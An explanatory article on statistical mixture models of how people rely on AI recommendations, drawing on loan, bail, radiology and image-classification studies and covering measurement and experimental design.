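# Types of decision-maker in AI-assisted decisions: modelling people as a mixture of reliance strategies

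## Reliance on AI recommendations and the idea of a mixture

In an AI-assisted decision, an AI system gives a recommendation and a person makes the final choice. Banks, hospitals and courts use this arrangement partly because they want a person to be accountable for the result. Some people nearly always take the advice, some ignore it, and others weigh it against their own judgement. A mixture model is a statistical model in which each observation comes from one of several unobserved types. For AI-assisted decisions, it estimates how each type of decision-maker responds to the advice and how common each type is.

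In one task used in this research, ordinary people predict whether a loan applicant will default. The screen shows seven facts about the applicant: loan amount, interest rate, repayment period, monthly instalment, annual income, credit score and homeownership. It also shows the AI's recommendation (default or no default) with a confidence score. In *Mix and Match*, Lu, Mahmood and colleagues (2024) fitted a mixture model to decisions from this task.

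Suppose three participants, Ana, Ben and Carla, assess the same applicant. Without the AI, each would predict "repay" with about 65% confidence. The AI recommends "default" with 85% confidence. Ana switches to "default" because she always follows the AI. Ben stays with "repay" because he ignores it. Carla switches because the AI's confidence is higher than hers. For the next applicant, all three again lean towards "repay" at 65%, and the AI again recommends "default", but with 55% confidence. Ana switches and Ben stays, as before, but Carla now stays too because the AI's confidence is lower than hers.

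Ana and Carla gave the same answer for the first applicant, so nobody could have told from it that they were using different reliance strategies. A reliance strategy is a rule that turns a person's own judgement and the AI's recommendation into a final decision.

### Reliance and its errors

Reliance is how likely a person is to follow the AI's recommendation because the AI gave it. The word "because" matters here. If Ben already expects a default and the AI recommends "default", his answer matches the advice without owing anything to it. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, therefore define the reliance level as a conditional probability:

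γ = Pr[ a = y^AI | y^AI ≠ y^H ]

Here a is the final decision, y^AI is the AI's recommendation and y^H is the person's own judgement before advice. The bar means "given that", so γ is the probability that the final decision matches the AI's recommendation when the person's first judgement differs from it. Decisions where the two differ are called disagreement trials. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (Von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) also excludes all cases where the first answer and the advice agree.

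*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2024) uses a looser measure, adherence, which counts every final decision that matches the AI's recommendation. Suppose Ben and the AI are each right about 80% of applicants and make their errors independently. They will agree on 68% of applicants (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), so Ben scores 68% for adherence and zero for reliance.

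Reliance also differs from trust, which is an attitude towards the system rather than a behaviour. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that neither guarantees the other. For example, someone short of time may follow an AI they distrust.

Over-reliance is following recommendations that should have been rejected, and under-reliance is rejecting recommendations that should have been followed. Researchers disagree on which cases to count. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found three schemes in use. Ten experiments considered only the advice and the final answer, ten also considered whether the person had changed their mind, and two considered whether the AI's influence had helped or harmed. If a person's first answer is wrong and they keep it after the AI gives the same wrong answer, this counts as over-reliance under the first scheme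 but is left out under the second, because the person changed nothing. Over-reliance rates from two studies may therefore not be comparable. The definition by disagreement trials fits the second scheme.

Whether a person should have followed an AI's advice also depends on how reliance is graded. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, distinguish outcome-graded from strategy-graded reliance. Under outcome grading, following the AI was appropriate if the AI turned out to be right, whereas under strategy grading it was appropriate if the AI could be expected to do better than the person. In one of their examples, two loan applications have identical features and receive the same AI advice, "unlikely to default", but one borrower repays and the other defaults. By outcome grading, following the advice was right in the first case and wrong in the second, though nobody could have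 told the two apart. In another example, the person is right 60% of the time and the AI 99.999% of the time. If the person is unsure and defers to the AI on the one occasion when it errs, that reliance is inappropriate by outcome grading.

These examples make a good case for strategy grading, but it is harder to do than counting outcomes because it requires a model of when the person or the AI is likely to be right. Expected performance also depends on the information used to calculate it. Fok and Weld list several candidates: the past record alone, the record together with the details of the case, or the record together with the AI's recommendation. A photographer who knows that automatic exposure fails on snow will override the camera only there, while someone who knows only its average record never would. Still, a reliance strategy is a rule that a person applies before the outcome is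 known, so expected performance is the fairer standard for judging it. Most published error rates are nevertheless based on outcomes.

### How often people follow, and how well they choose

A reliance level does not show whether the person followed the right recommendations. Schoeffer and colleagues give an example with ten yes-or-no decisions, in which the AI is right on seven and the person follows seven of its ten recommendations. If the person follows the seven correct ones and overrides the rest, all ten decisions are right. If the person overrides three correct recommendations and accepts all three wrong ones, only four decisions are right. A person who cannot tell good advice from bad, and accepts 70% of each, gets 58% right on average. The same reliance level can therefore lead to accuracy anywhere from 40% to 100%.

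Guo and colleagues turn this distinction into a measurement. They imagine an ideal decision-maker who sees the case, the person's own answer and the AI's answer, and always picks whichever has the better expected payoff. Call that ideal score R. A second ideal decision-maker is just as perceptive but must follow the AI exactly as often as the real person did; call this score Rᵐ. The real person's score is B. The shortfall R − B then splits in two:

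- reliance loss, (R − Rᵐ)/Δ, which comes from following the AI too often or too seldom;
- discrimination loss, (Rᵐ − B)/Δ, which comes from following it on the wrong cases.

Δ measures how much R improves on the better of two crude policies, always following the AI and always following the person.

Guo and colleagues applied the split to an earlier experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Participants followed the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, but the reliance loss was very small, and nearly all the shortfall was discrimination loss. The size of that result should be treated with some caution because almost every question in such data is unique. The main estimate of the ideal score therefore in effect lets the ideal decision-maker learn from the outcomes it is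 scored on, which inflates the score. Guo and colleagues repeated the analysis with similar cases grouped together and reached the same conclusions.

More recent data show the opposite error, too little reliance. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten data sets with 41,809 decisions by 1,229 people, on tasks from skin-cancer diagnosis to spotting fake hotel reviews. When the AI disagreed with a person and was right, the person adopted its answer 34% of the time. When it disagreed and was wrong, the person gave up their own correct answer 20% of the time. People were therefore only 14 percentage points more likely to follow good advice than bad. Always following the AI would have settled roughly 62% of the disagreements correctly, whereas these figures imply that people settled about 52% correctly. Berger and colleagues attribute the shortfall both to too little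 reliance and to too little discrimination between good and bad advice.

Together, those rates mean that people followed the AI on about 29% of disagreement trials. Different patterns of behaviour could produce this figure. Everyone might have followed the AI in about three in ten disagreements, or 29% of people might have been like Ana and the rest like Ben. Or everyone might have been like Carla, with the AI's confidence exceeding their own in 29% of the disagreements. The distinction matters in practice because a more accurate confidence score would improve Carla's decisions but not change Ana's or Ben's.

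### The mixture formula

A mixture model puts this possibility into one line:

p(data) = Σₖ shareₖ × p(data | type k)

For now, "data" means all the decisions of one person. The left side is the probability that the model gives to those decisions. The index k numbers the types from 1 to K, and Σₖ means a sum over all of them. Shareₖ is the fraction of people who belong to type k, and the shares add up to one. The last factor, p(data | type k), is the probability that somebody of type k would have made exactly these decisions, which depends on the type's reliance strategy. With K = 1, the sum has a single term and the formula becomes a one-type model, which gives everyone the same strategy and the same parameters.

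In an invented example, Ana's type makes up 30% of people, Ben's 20% and Carla's 50%. For simplicity, each type has a single probability of following the AI on a disagreement trial: 0.95 for Ana's type, 0.05 for Ben's and 0.5 for Carla's. A new participant follows the AI on four disagreement trials and rejects it on the fifth. The probability of that sequence is 0.95⁴ × 0.05, or about 0.041, for Ana's type, about six in a million for Ben's, and 0.5⁵, or about 0.031, for Carla's. Weighting each probability by the type's share and adding the results gives p(data) ≈ 0.028.

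Carla's type contributes 56% of that total and Ana's 44%. Each percentage is that type's responsibility, the probability, given the data, that it produced the decisions. Ana's type fits the run better, but Carla's has the higher responsibility because it is more common. Five decisions are enough to rule out Ben's type, but not to distinguish clearly between the other two.

A person's type is latent, which means that the data don't record it. The model infers the types from the pattern of decisions and gives each person a probability for each type. When people see the advice together with the task, as they often do, their own first judgement is also latent, and the model has to infer it too.

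Multiplying 0.95 by itself four times is valid only if, once a person's type is fixed, each decision is independent of the others. The decisions are not independent if the person sees the AI make a mistake and trusts it less from then on. This kind of learning is more likely in experiments that reveal the right answer after every trial.

### Where the approach came from

Economists sorted people into types this way well before the method was applied to AI advice. In *Risk and Rationality*, Bruhin, Fehr-Duda and Epper (2010) fitted a mixture model to three experiments, two Swiss and one Chinese, in which people made many choices over real gains and losses. Roughly 80% of the participants distorted probabilities, as prospect theory predicts; they may, for instance, give an unlikely prize more weight than its odds warrant. The other 20% weighted probabilities almost at face value and behaved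 essentially as if maximising their expected winnings. The model assigned individuals to one type or the other with probabilities close to one, a much clearer split than the 56 to 44 above. Such certainty is easier to reach with many choices from each person, which studies of AI advice do not always have.

Research on reliance has a separate and older history. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) recounts that human-factors researchers were measuring people's reliance on automated systems by the early 1990s, and that studies of AI advice surged around 2020. Models of the individual decision followed. In 2022, Wang, Lu and Yin used ideas from prospect theory to build a model with one set of parameters for everybody. In their model, the decision-maker forms a distorted estimate of the chance that the AI is right, works out the value of accepting and of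 rejecting its recommendation, and is more likely to choose the option with the higher value.

A second model from 2022 comes from *AI-Assisted Decision-making*, in which Tejeda, Kumar and colleagues asked people to classify blurred images with an AI's help. They estimated how likely people were to switch to the AI's answer at each combination of their own confidence and the AI's. The model is hierarchical, so each person has their own parameters, drawn from a continuous population distribution. Lu and colleagues count it among the models built on an "average" decision-maker, which is not quite accurate, because it lets people differ as much as the data support, though it does not sort them into types. A mixture model therefore has to do better than both the assumption that everyone is alike and the assumption that people differ only by degree.

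With the Mix and Match model of 2024, Lu and colleagues extended mixtures to AI-assisted decisions. Each of the model's K types forms a judgement, combines it with the AI's advice and accepts or rejects the recommendation according to expected utility. They fitted the model to the loan task and to two others, predicting diabetes and income, and found two or three types in each. Bruhin and colleagues assign each person to a type, whereas Mix and Match gives each decision its own set of responsibilities, so one participant can decide like Ana on one loan application and like Carla on the next.

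## Checking whether an average hides different kinds of people

Before fitting a mixture model, researchers can check whether people differ more than expected by chance. If they don't, a one-type model is enough. Researchers need each person's decisions separately for this check, because very different groups can have the same average.

### Two misleading averages

Suppose the AI in the loan task is right about 80% of applicants and people alone are right about 70%. In one group, half the people always follow the AI, like Ana, and half never do, like Ben. Ana's half gets 80% right and Ben's half gets 70% right, so the group's mean accuracy is 75%. In another group, everybody tosses a coin for each applicant and follows the AI if it lands heads. Their mean accuracy is also 75%.

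We can tell the two groups apart by counting each person's switches on disagreement trials. Over ten such trials, everyone in the Ana-and-Ben group switches either ten times or never. The coin-tossers switch about five times each, with a standard deviation of 1.6, and only about one in 500 of them would switch zero or ten times. Individual accuracy separates the groups much less reliably. If people and the AI err independently, it takes about 26 applicants to produce ten disagreement trials. Over that many applicants, a person's accuracy varies by chance with a standard deviation of 8 or 9 percentage points, nearly as much as the 10-point gap between Ana and Ben.

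An average can also distort the shape of a response. Suppose that the probability of accepting a recommendation rises with the AI's confidence c along an S-shaped curve:

P(accept) = 1 / (1 + e^(−20(c − m)))

The midpoint m is the AI confidence at which a person accepts half the time, and the slope of 20 makes the curve steep. Dana's midpoint is 0.55 and Eli's is 0.85. When the AI is 70% confident, Dana accepts 95% of the time and Eli 5%. Their average is 50%, which describes neither of them. A designer who saw only the average might wrongly conclude that users are undecided at this confidence and add an explanation to help them decide.

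The averaged curve is also too shallow. Acceptance rises from 25% at a confidence of 0.55 to 75% at 0.85, and a single S-shaped curve through those two points has a slope of about 7. A one-type model fitted to these data would therefore describe a person who responds only weakly to the AI's confidence, although both people respond to it sharply.

Psychologists met the same problem in studies of learning. *One Giant Leap for Categorizers* recounts William Estes's early warning that infinitely many sets of individual curves could produce the same mean curve. People learning to sort objects by a rule may each discover it suddenly but at different times, so the average rises gradually as more of them find it. *Slow or sudden*, a review of learning research in neuroscience, traces the objection to group averages to the 1930s and notes that averaging across animals hides how abruptly many of them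 go from novice to expert.

Averages over trials can mislead in the same way. In many advice experiments, people estimate a number, see somebody else's estimate and then revise their own. Researchers measure the weight of advice, which is the fraction of the distance to the advice that the person moves. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024) notes that such experiments typically report a mean weight of about 0.3. People could produce that mean by moving 30% of the way every time, or by ignoring the advice on 70% of trials and adopting it completely on the other 30%. A histogram of all the weights would distinguish these two patterns, but peaks at zero and one would not show whether different people were using different strategies or the same people were changing strategy between trials.

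Love and colleagues therefore collected enough decisions to study each person separately. Their 89 participants judged the proportions of blue and orange in a display over 110 trials, most of which included a machine's recommendation. The pooled histogram of weights on the advice had peaks at zero and one, but these came mainly from the common practice of setting weights below zero to zero and weights above one to one. For most participants, a straight line fit the data best, meaning that they moved a roughly constant fraction of the way towards the advice, however far away it was. This model fit best for 63 people in the first phase and 50 in the last, but for only 36 in both. The formal comparison did not include a model that switches between ignoring and adopting the advice, so the evidence against such switching comes from the individual plots. Participants also saw the correct answer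 after every trial, which may have helped them settle on one strategy. Still, the average in this experiment was a fair guide to what many individuals did.

### Testing for excess spread

The coin-tossing example leads to a simple test. If each of N people faces m disagreement trials and, under a one-type model, everybody switches with the same probability p on every trial, the number of switches per person follows a binomial distribution with variance m × p × (1 − p). The test divides the variance of the actual counts across people by this binomial variance, with p estimated from the pooled data.

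Chance alone would produce a ratio near 1. With 100 people, the ratio would exceed about 1.25 by chance less than 5% of the time. For the group made up of Anas and Bens, the variance of the counts is 25 and the binomial variance is 2.5, so the ratio is 10. The test also detects milder differences. If half the people switch on 30% of trials and half on 70%, the ratio is about 2.4 with ten trials per person. Statisticians use the term "overdispersion" for variance greater than a model predicts.

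If people have different switch probabilities with variance σ², the expected variance of the counts is:

Var(switches) = m p(1 − p) + m(m − 1)σ²

Here p is the average probability. The first term comes from chance and the second from real variation between people. Subtracting the first term from the observed variance and dividing by m(m − 1) therefore estimates σ². With one disagreement trial per person, the second term is zero, so the data can't show whether people differ, however many take part. A large σ² does not show that people fall into separate types, because a continuous range of switch probabilities can produce the same σ².

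The formula also assumes that all trials are alike, which is rarely true. When everyone sees the same mixture of easy and hard cases, the binomial variance overstates how much the counts would vary by chance. Suppose that half the people always switch on the same four cases out of ten, and the other half always switch on those four and two more. The counts are all 4 or 6, with a variance of 1, so the ratio is only 0.4 and the test would miss the real difference between the two groups.

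Excess spread can also appear when people use the same strategy but see different cases. If half of a group happens to get recommendations with 90% confidence and the other half with 55%, people who all decide like Carla will look like a mix of Anas and Bens.

Differences in skill can do the same, because they change which cases become disagreement trials. Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time, and two people respond to its advice in the same way. When they disagree with it, both accept 60% of its good advice and 20% of its bad advice. If one of them is right 95% of the time, most of that person's disagreements with the AI are the AI's errors, and they switch on about 27% of disagreement trials. If the other is right 60% of the time, most disagreements are their own errors, and they switch on about 49%.

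One remedy is to calculate each person's switch rate separately for correct and incorrect advice, as Berger and colleagues did in the data sets that recorded a first answer. They then averaged the rates within each data set, but this test requires the individual rates. In data sets without a first answer, they compared people who saw advice with a control group on each case, which gives an acceptance rate per case rather than per person.

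Regression can estimate how features of the case affect switching, adjusting for several at once. A mixed regression can also give each person their own baseline tendency to switch. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) fitted one to disagreement trials only. When a participant's first decision took twice as long, the likelihood of switching was 18% lower. Participants who saw a text explanation were 6.5 times as likely to switch as those who saw none. An analyst who ignored such effects could mistake a difference in explanations for a difference between people.

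A more general method is to fit a one-type model that takes account of the AI's confidence, the person's own confidence and anything else that matters, then use it to simulate each participant's decisions on the cases that participant saw. Repeating this a thousand times shows how much switch rates would vary between participants if everyone used the same strategy. If the real spread is larger than nearly all the simulated ones, the one-type model is missing something about people. The same comparison should be made separately for high-confidence and low-confidence advice, because Carla and a coin-tosser can have the same overall switch rate.

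### Bail judges who override an algorithm

Professionals making real decisions also differ by more than chance. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large US city between October 2016 and March 2020. For each defendant, an algorithm scored the risk of misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest, and recommended release or detention. Judges could override the recommendation for any reason, and did so in 12% of cases where it was release and 54% where it was detention.

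A lenient judge releases riskier people, so comparing raw misconduct rates would make lenient judges look like poor predictors. Angelova and colleagues instead compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's release rate. If a judge released 85% of defendants, they asked how much misconduct there would have been if the algorithm had released the 85% with the lowest risk scores.

Misconduct is visible only among defendants whom a judge released, but the algorithm would also have released some defendants whom judges jailed. To estimate what those defendants would have done, the researchers used the fact that the court assigned judges almost at random within a given shift and period, so that judges saw similar defendants. They took all defendants below a given risk score and plotted each judge's misconduct rate against the share of those defendants the judge released. They then extended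 the fitted line to a release rate of 100% to estimate how much misconduct there would have been if every defendant in that group had gone free. Repeating this for a series of risk scores gave the algorithm's misconduct rate at each release rate.

By this method, the misconduct rate would have been 14.7% if judges had released every defendant, but it was 15.9% among those they actually released. The defendants they released were therefore riskier, on average, than defendants as a whole.

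Misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges than it would have been under the algorithm at the same release rates. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. About 69% did worse than a random choice of whom to release (standard error 14 points). These results depend heavily on the extrapolation. With only best-case and worst-case assumptions about the detained defendants, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%. But when the researchers extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the best or worst for the remaining defendants, the share was still at least 87%.

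Judges also varied a good deal. A judge at the 90th percentile had a misconduct rate 6.6 percentage points above that of a judge at the 10th. This gap probably overstates the true spread, because the individual rates contain sampling error. The shares of 90% and 10% allow for that error, using a model in which judges' true differences from the algorithm follow a normal distribution. If that distribution has a mean of 2.4 points and 90% of it lies above zero, its standard deviation is about 1.9 points and the gap between its 90th and 10th percentiles is roughly 5 points.

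The model assumes that judges vary along a continuum, following a normal distribution. "90% worse, 10% better" therefore gives the shares of that distribution on either side of zero, not the sizes of two distinct groups of judges. The variation between judges seems real, because when Angelova and colleagues split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half, they found a correlation of 0.64 between the two halves after allowing for noise.

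Judges who did well and judges who did badly overrode the algorithm at similar rates, at similar risk scores and for defendants who looked similar in the data the algorithm had. They differed in how they used other information. For instance, the weaker judges were less likely to release people with an out-of-state address, which predicted little. They also reacted to irrelevant events. After hearing a case in which an unrelated defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they cut their release rate by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the stronger judges hardly changed theirs.

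The researchers tested whether eight characteristics, including experience, political affiliation and how often a judge overrode the algorithm, predicted performance. Only a background in law enforcement did. Judges with that background were 25 percentage points less likely to be among the stronger judges. This could easily be a chance finding, because the researchers ran eight tests and the estimate is only about two standard errors from zero.

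### Radiologists with and without AI

An experiment with 140 radiologists directly measured how much AI helped each of them. They read chest X-rays from 324 patients, with and without AI predictions, and gave a probability from 0 to 100 for each of 15 findings, such as fluid around the lungs. The researchers took the average judgement of five specialists as the truth. A radiologist's error was the distance between their probability and that average, and the effect of AI was how much that error fell when the AI's predictions were on screen.

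Averaged over all 15 findings, the effect of AI on a radiologist's error ranged from an increase of 1.3 points to a reduction of 1.4. For judging whether an X-ray was abnormal at all, it ranged from an increase of 8.9 points to a reduction of 5.6. Without AI, the radiologists' average errors ranged from about 6 to 14 points, so differences of this size could change how a radiologist ranks among colleagues.

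With a limited number of cases per person, some radiologists will look as if AI helped or harmed them purely by luck. To reduce this noise, the researchers used empirical Bayes shrinkage, which pulls each person's measured effect towards the group mean, and pulls harder when the measurement is less precise:

adjusted effect = (s² × μ + σ² × x) / (s² + σ²)

Here x is the radiologist's measured effect, s is its standard error, μ is the mean effect across radiologists and σ² is the variance of the true effects. The researchers estimated σ² by subtracting the average squared standard error from the variance of the measured effects, much as the test for excess spread subtracts the binomial variance. Suppose μ is 0.1, σ is 0.5 and a radiologist's measured effect is an improvement of 2 points. The adjusted effect is about 0.5 if the standard error is 1, and about 1.6 if the standard error is 0.25.

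The researchers then looked for characteristics that would predict who benefits, using survey answers from 136 radiologists about years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging and previous use of AI tools. None of these predicted the overall effect, alone or combined. When a model using all three split the radiologists into those predicted to benefit less and those predicted to benefit more, the average improvements were 0.09 and 0.07 points. Splitting them by their own adjusted effects gave averages of −0.36 and 0.47. That gap is bound to be large because the split uses the outcome itself, but it shows the largest gap a perfect predictor could achieve. The averages for the two predicted groups were uncertain by about 0.3 points either way, so a modest relationship remains possible.

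Skill also failed to predict how much radiologists benefited from AI. In a simple analysis, those with larger errors on their own seemed to gain more, by about 0.36 points for each extra point of error. But the unassisted error is also used to calculate the benefit, so someone who has bad luck on the unassisted cases looks both less skilled and more improved. When the researchers measured skill on one set of cases and benefit on another, the relationship was no longer statistically significant. Anyone who plans to give AI only to the weaker members of a team should check for the same artefact.

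### Why differing benefit does not establish different strategies

Benefit depends on skill as well as strategy. Suppose two people always follow an AI that is right 80% of the time. One is right 70% of the time without it and gains 10 percentage points, while the other is right 90% of the time without it and loses 10. A third person, who is right 80% of the time without the AI, will score 80% whether they always follow it or never do. Sorting people by benefit would therefore separate the first two people, who share a strategy, and group together people with opposite strategies.

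The bail judges are a real example of people who perform differently without visibly differing in how often they depart from the advice. For the radiologists, a simple difference in skill does not seem to explain who gained. They may have given the AI different weight, or differed in how well they recognised its mistakes. When the AI's probability was within 20 points of the truth, its help reduced their error by 0.7 points on average, but when it was more than 80 points off, their error rose by 17 points. Most of the radiologists also read different random selections of cases, so some of the variation may come from the cases.

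Choosing between these explanations requires knowing what each person would have decided without the advice. The bail records contain only the recommendation and the final decision, so they show whether the two matched but not whether the person would have decided differently without the recommendation. In the X-ray experiment, 33 of the radiologists read the same cases both with and without AI, in sessions at least two weeks apart. Their paired readings are closer to the data needed to model reliance strategies. The other 107 never read the same case both ways.

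## Collecting decisions from which reliance can be inferred

Like Ben, people can match the AI's recommendation without relying on it, and such agreement is common. In the ten data sets that Berger and colleagues pooled, people working alone disagreed with the AI on only about 33% of cases, so they would have matched it on the other two-thirds even if they had ignored it. To separate this agreement from reliance, researchers can ask for each person's own answer before showing the advice, or estimate that answer from other decisions made without AI.

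### Asking for a first answer

In the sequential design, each person answers, sees the AI's advice and may then revise their answer. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) gives a typical procedure. Participants read a person's profile, made a yes-or-no prediction and rated their confidence on a seven-point scale. They then saw the AI's prediction with an explanation. To show that they had read it, they had to pick out the features the AI had highlighted. Finally, they made their prediction again and rated their confidence again.

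This design directly records when a person disagrees with the AI and what they do about it. It also records their confidence before the advice, which matters for anyone who decides like Carla. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), 27 participants produced 206 disagreement trials, or about eight each. Participants who were more confident in their first answer were less likely to adopt the AI's answer (odds ratio 0.58, 95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.75). The analysis adjusted for whether each answer was right, so the result is not simply due to confident people being right more often. But the odds ratio is an average over all 27 people, so it does not show whether all of them weighed their own confidence or only some did.

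In the concurrent design, the advice appears with the task and the person answers once. Tejeda and colleagues point out that many real applications work this way, because showing the recommendation immediately simplifies the work and can save time. However, researchers cannot observe what the person would have answered without the advice.

### Whether a first answer changes behaviour

People who have already committed to an answer may be reluctant to change it. People who see the advice first may anchor on it, meaning that they start from it and adjust too little. Both effects would make reliance look lower in a sequential experiment than in a concurrent one.

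*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compared the two designs with 19 veterinary radiologists. Each examined X-rays of 40 dogs and decided which of 33 findings were present. Eleven saw the AI's assessment from the start, and eight made provisional diagnoses before seeing it. When the AI flagged a finding, the first group reported it 71% of the time and the second 65%. Each figure has a standard error of 3 percentage points, so this difference alone is weak evidence.

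The results near the AI's threshold are more convincing. The AI flagged a finding when its confidence was at least 60%, so findings just below and just above that level should look similar to a radiologist. In the group that saw the AI immediately, the reporting rate rose from 20% just below the threshold to 48% just above it. In the group that answered first, it rose from 25% to 40%.

Radiologists who had answered first revised only 70 of 10,560 diagnoses, and about 5% of those that conflicted with the AI. The published figures imply that they had found about 61% of the flagged findings on their own, and then accepted the AI's flag for about 10% of those they had missed. If the other group would also have found 61% alone, its members must have accepted the flag for about 26% of the findings they would otherwise have missed. That estimate is rough, with a standard error of about 11 points,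 but it suggests that a sequential experiment could make people look more like Ben than they would be in ordinary work, and so exaggerate the share of people who ignore the AI.

Asking for a first answer did not noticeably lengthen the task. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, although times varied so much that a moderate difference could have gone undetected.

Several other experiments found little difference in accuracy between the designs. Guo and colleagues reanalysed one of these, on predicting whether offenders would be rearrested, and found that the best attainable scores differed between the two groups. This casts doubt on the conclusion that people did equally well under both designs. Accuracy is also a poor test of whether reliance has changed, because someone who accepts more good advice and more bad advice can end up with the same score. The veterinary radiologists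 showed this pattern on the findings with the most reliable labels. Those who saw the AI immediately were right more often when the AI was right (96% against 94%) and less often when it was wrong (62% against 66%).

### Estimating the missing answer

Tejeda and colleagues designed their model to infer the first answers that a concurrent experiment hides. Their participants alternated between blocks of images with AI help and blocks without it. The unaided blocks provide information about how skilled each person is and how difficult each image is. The model combines these into θ, the probability that a particular person would classify a particular image correctly alone:

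log(θ / (1 − θ)) = s × a − d

Here a is the person's ability, d is the image's difficulty and s is how sharply the image separates more able people from less able ones. Each participant saw the images in a random order, so about 15 people classified a typical image unaided and about 45 classified it with help. The model can estimate the image's difficulty from the first group and apply the estimate to the second, so nobody has to classify the same image twice.

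If the person would have been wrong, the model treats all the wrong options as equally likely. With L options, each wrong one has probability w = (1 − θ)/(L − 1). When the person's own answer differs from the AI's, they switch with probability α. When the two agree, they stay. The probability that the final decision matches the AI is therefore:

- θ + (1 − θ)α when the AI is correct;
- w + (1 − w)α when the AI is wrong.

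In both formulas, the part before the plus sign is independent agreement and the part after it is switching.

In a task with two options, w is 1 − θ. Suppose Finn is right 90% of the time alone and never switches to the AI's answer (θ = 0.9, α = 0), while Gita guesses but switches on 80% of disagreements (θ = 0.5, α = 0.8). Both agree with a correct AI 90% of the time (for Gita, 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8). When the AI is wrong, Finn agrees with it 10% of the time and Gita still agrees 90% of the time. Agreement rates alone could therefore hardly distinguish them in an experiment with a nearly perfect AI.

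With two options, the two agreement rates add up to 1 + α only if people are equally skilled on the cases that the AI gets right and the cases it gets wrong. Researchers can then skip the unaided trials and find α by adding the rates and subtracting one, which gives the right answer for both Finn and Gita. But if Finn, working alone, were right on 90% of the cases the AI gets right and 60% of those it gets wrong, he would agree with the AI 90% and 40% of the time. The same calculation would then give α = 0.3, even though Finn ignores the AI.

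Cases that are hard for the AI tend to be hard for people too. In the image experiment, participants' confidence before any assistance correlated with the AI's confidence at 0.28 to 0.47, depending on the AI. Estimating difficulty separately for each image guards against the error in the shortcut.

The estimate of θ has to be precise, especially for skilled people. Suppose someone agrees with a correct AI 94% of the time. Then α is 0.4 if θ is 0.90, but 0.25 if θ is 0.92 and 0.5 if θ is 0.88. Errors in θ matter much less when the AI is wrong. A person with θ = 0.90 and α = 0.4 agrees with a wrong AI 46% of the time, and the same errors in θ would still give an estimate of α between 0.39 and 0.41. A study of skilled people therefore needs a fair number of AI errors.

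Tejeda and colleagues let α depend on three levels of the person's confidence and four levels of the AI's, so each participant's reliance strategy is a table of 12 switching probabilities. Each participant had 192 assisted trials, an average of 16 per entry, and only the trials where the person and the AI disagreed provide information about switching. The model's hierarchical structure compensates by pulling poorly measured entries towards the population's values.

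Two simplifications could distort the results. Within each entry of the table, α is the same whether the AI is right or wrong, so the model cannot represent someone who recognises bad advice by looking at the image again. The researchers also fitted the model in two stages, treating the most likely first answers and confidence levels from the first stage as if they had observed them. This probably makes the estimated strategies look more certain than they are.

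### Comparing inferred and observed strategies

To test the model, Tejeda and colleagues ran a concurrent experiment with 60 people and a sequential one with 75. Participants sorted distorted pictures into 16 classes, such as chair, bicycle and elephant. Each worked with one of three AIs. On average, one AI was less accurate than people, one was about as accurate, and one was more accurate. The concurrent group classified 256 images, 64 of them without help, and the sequential group classified 192. Everyone saw the correct answer after each image.

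Assisted accuracy with the least, middle and most accurate AI was 57%, 62% and 68% in the concurrent group and 56%, 61% and 65% in the sequential group. A statistical comparison found no evidence of a difference between the groups, though each AI had only 20 to 25 users per design.

By the model's estimates, people in the concurrent group were more likely to switch when their own confidence was low, when the AI's was high and when the AI was more accurate overall. The switches observed in the sequential group followed the same pattern, with some differences in size. This is good evidence that the model can recover a population's average strategy, but weaker evidence about individuals, because the two experiments used different people. A mixture model of types must also get individual differences right, and a stricter test would put the same people through both designs.

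Participants also seemed to use the advice well. Tejeda and colleagues generated random strategies by filling each of the 12 entries with a number between 0 and 1, and calculated how accurate each strategy would have been. The average participant's strategy beat 97% of them with the least accurate AI, 87% with the middle one and 92% with the most accurate. But many random strategies are absurd, such as following the AI when the person is sure and the AI is not, and rejecting it when the reverse is true. Scoring near the top 10% therefore shows that people responded sensibly to confidence, but not that they came close to the best possible strategy. The feedback after every image probably helped too, and people outside the laboratory often get none.

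### How many decisions each person must make

As the earlier variance formula implies, one yes-or-no decision per person cannot reveal a mixture, however many people take part. Two decisions per person are still too few to identify a mixture of two types. Suppose half of one population switches with probability 0.3 and half with probability 0.7, while in another population 80% switch with probability 0.4 and 20% with probability 0.9. In both populations, 29% of people will switch twice, 42% once and 29% never.

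A model with K types requires at least 2K − 1 trials per person, so two types require three trials and three types require five. The model has K switching probabilities and K − 1 independent shares, which makes 2K − 1 unknowns. With m trials, a person can switch anywhere from 0 to m times. The proportions of people with each count add up to one, so the data provide only m independent numbers, and m must be at least 2K − 1. *On The Identifiability of Mixture Models from Grouped Samples* (2015) credits Blischke with showing in 1964 that this number of trials is necessary and sufficient for binomial mixtures.

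These must be disagreement trials. If people disagree with the AI on a third of cases, collecting five disagreements takes about 15 cases on average, and more for someone who agrees with the AI more often.

The minimum also assumes an unlimited number of participants. Three trials each are enough to make the two populations above differ, but only slightly. In the first, 31.5% of people will switch exactly once, compared with 35.1% in the second, so telling the populations apart reliably would take several hundred participants. With ten trials each, it begins to be possible to tell individuals apart. Someone with a switching probability of 0.9 has a 74% chance of switching at least nine times, compared with 15% for someone with a probability of 0.7.

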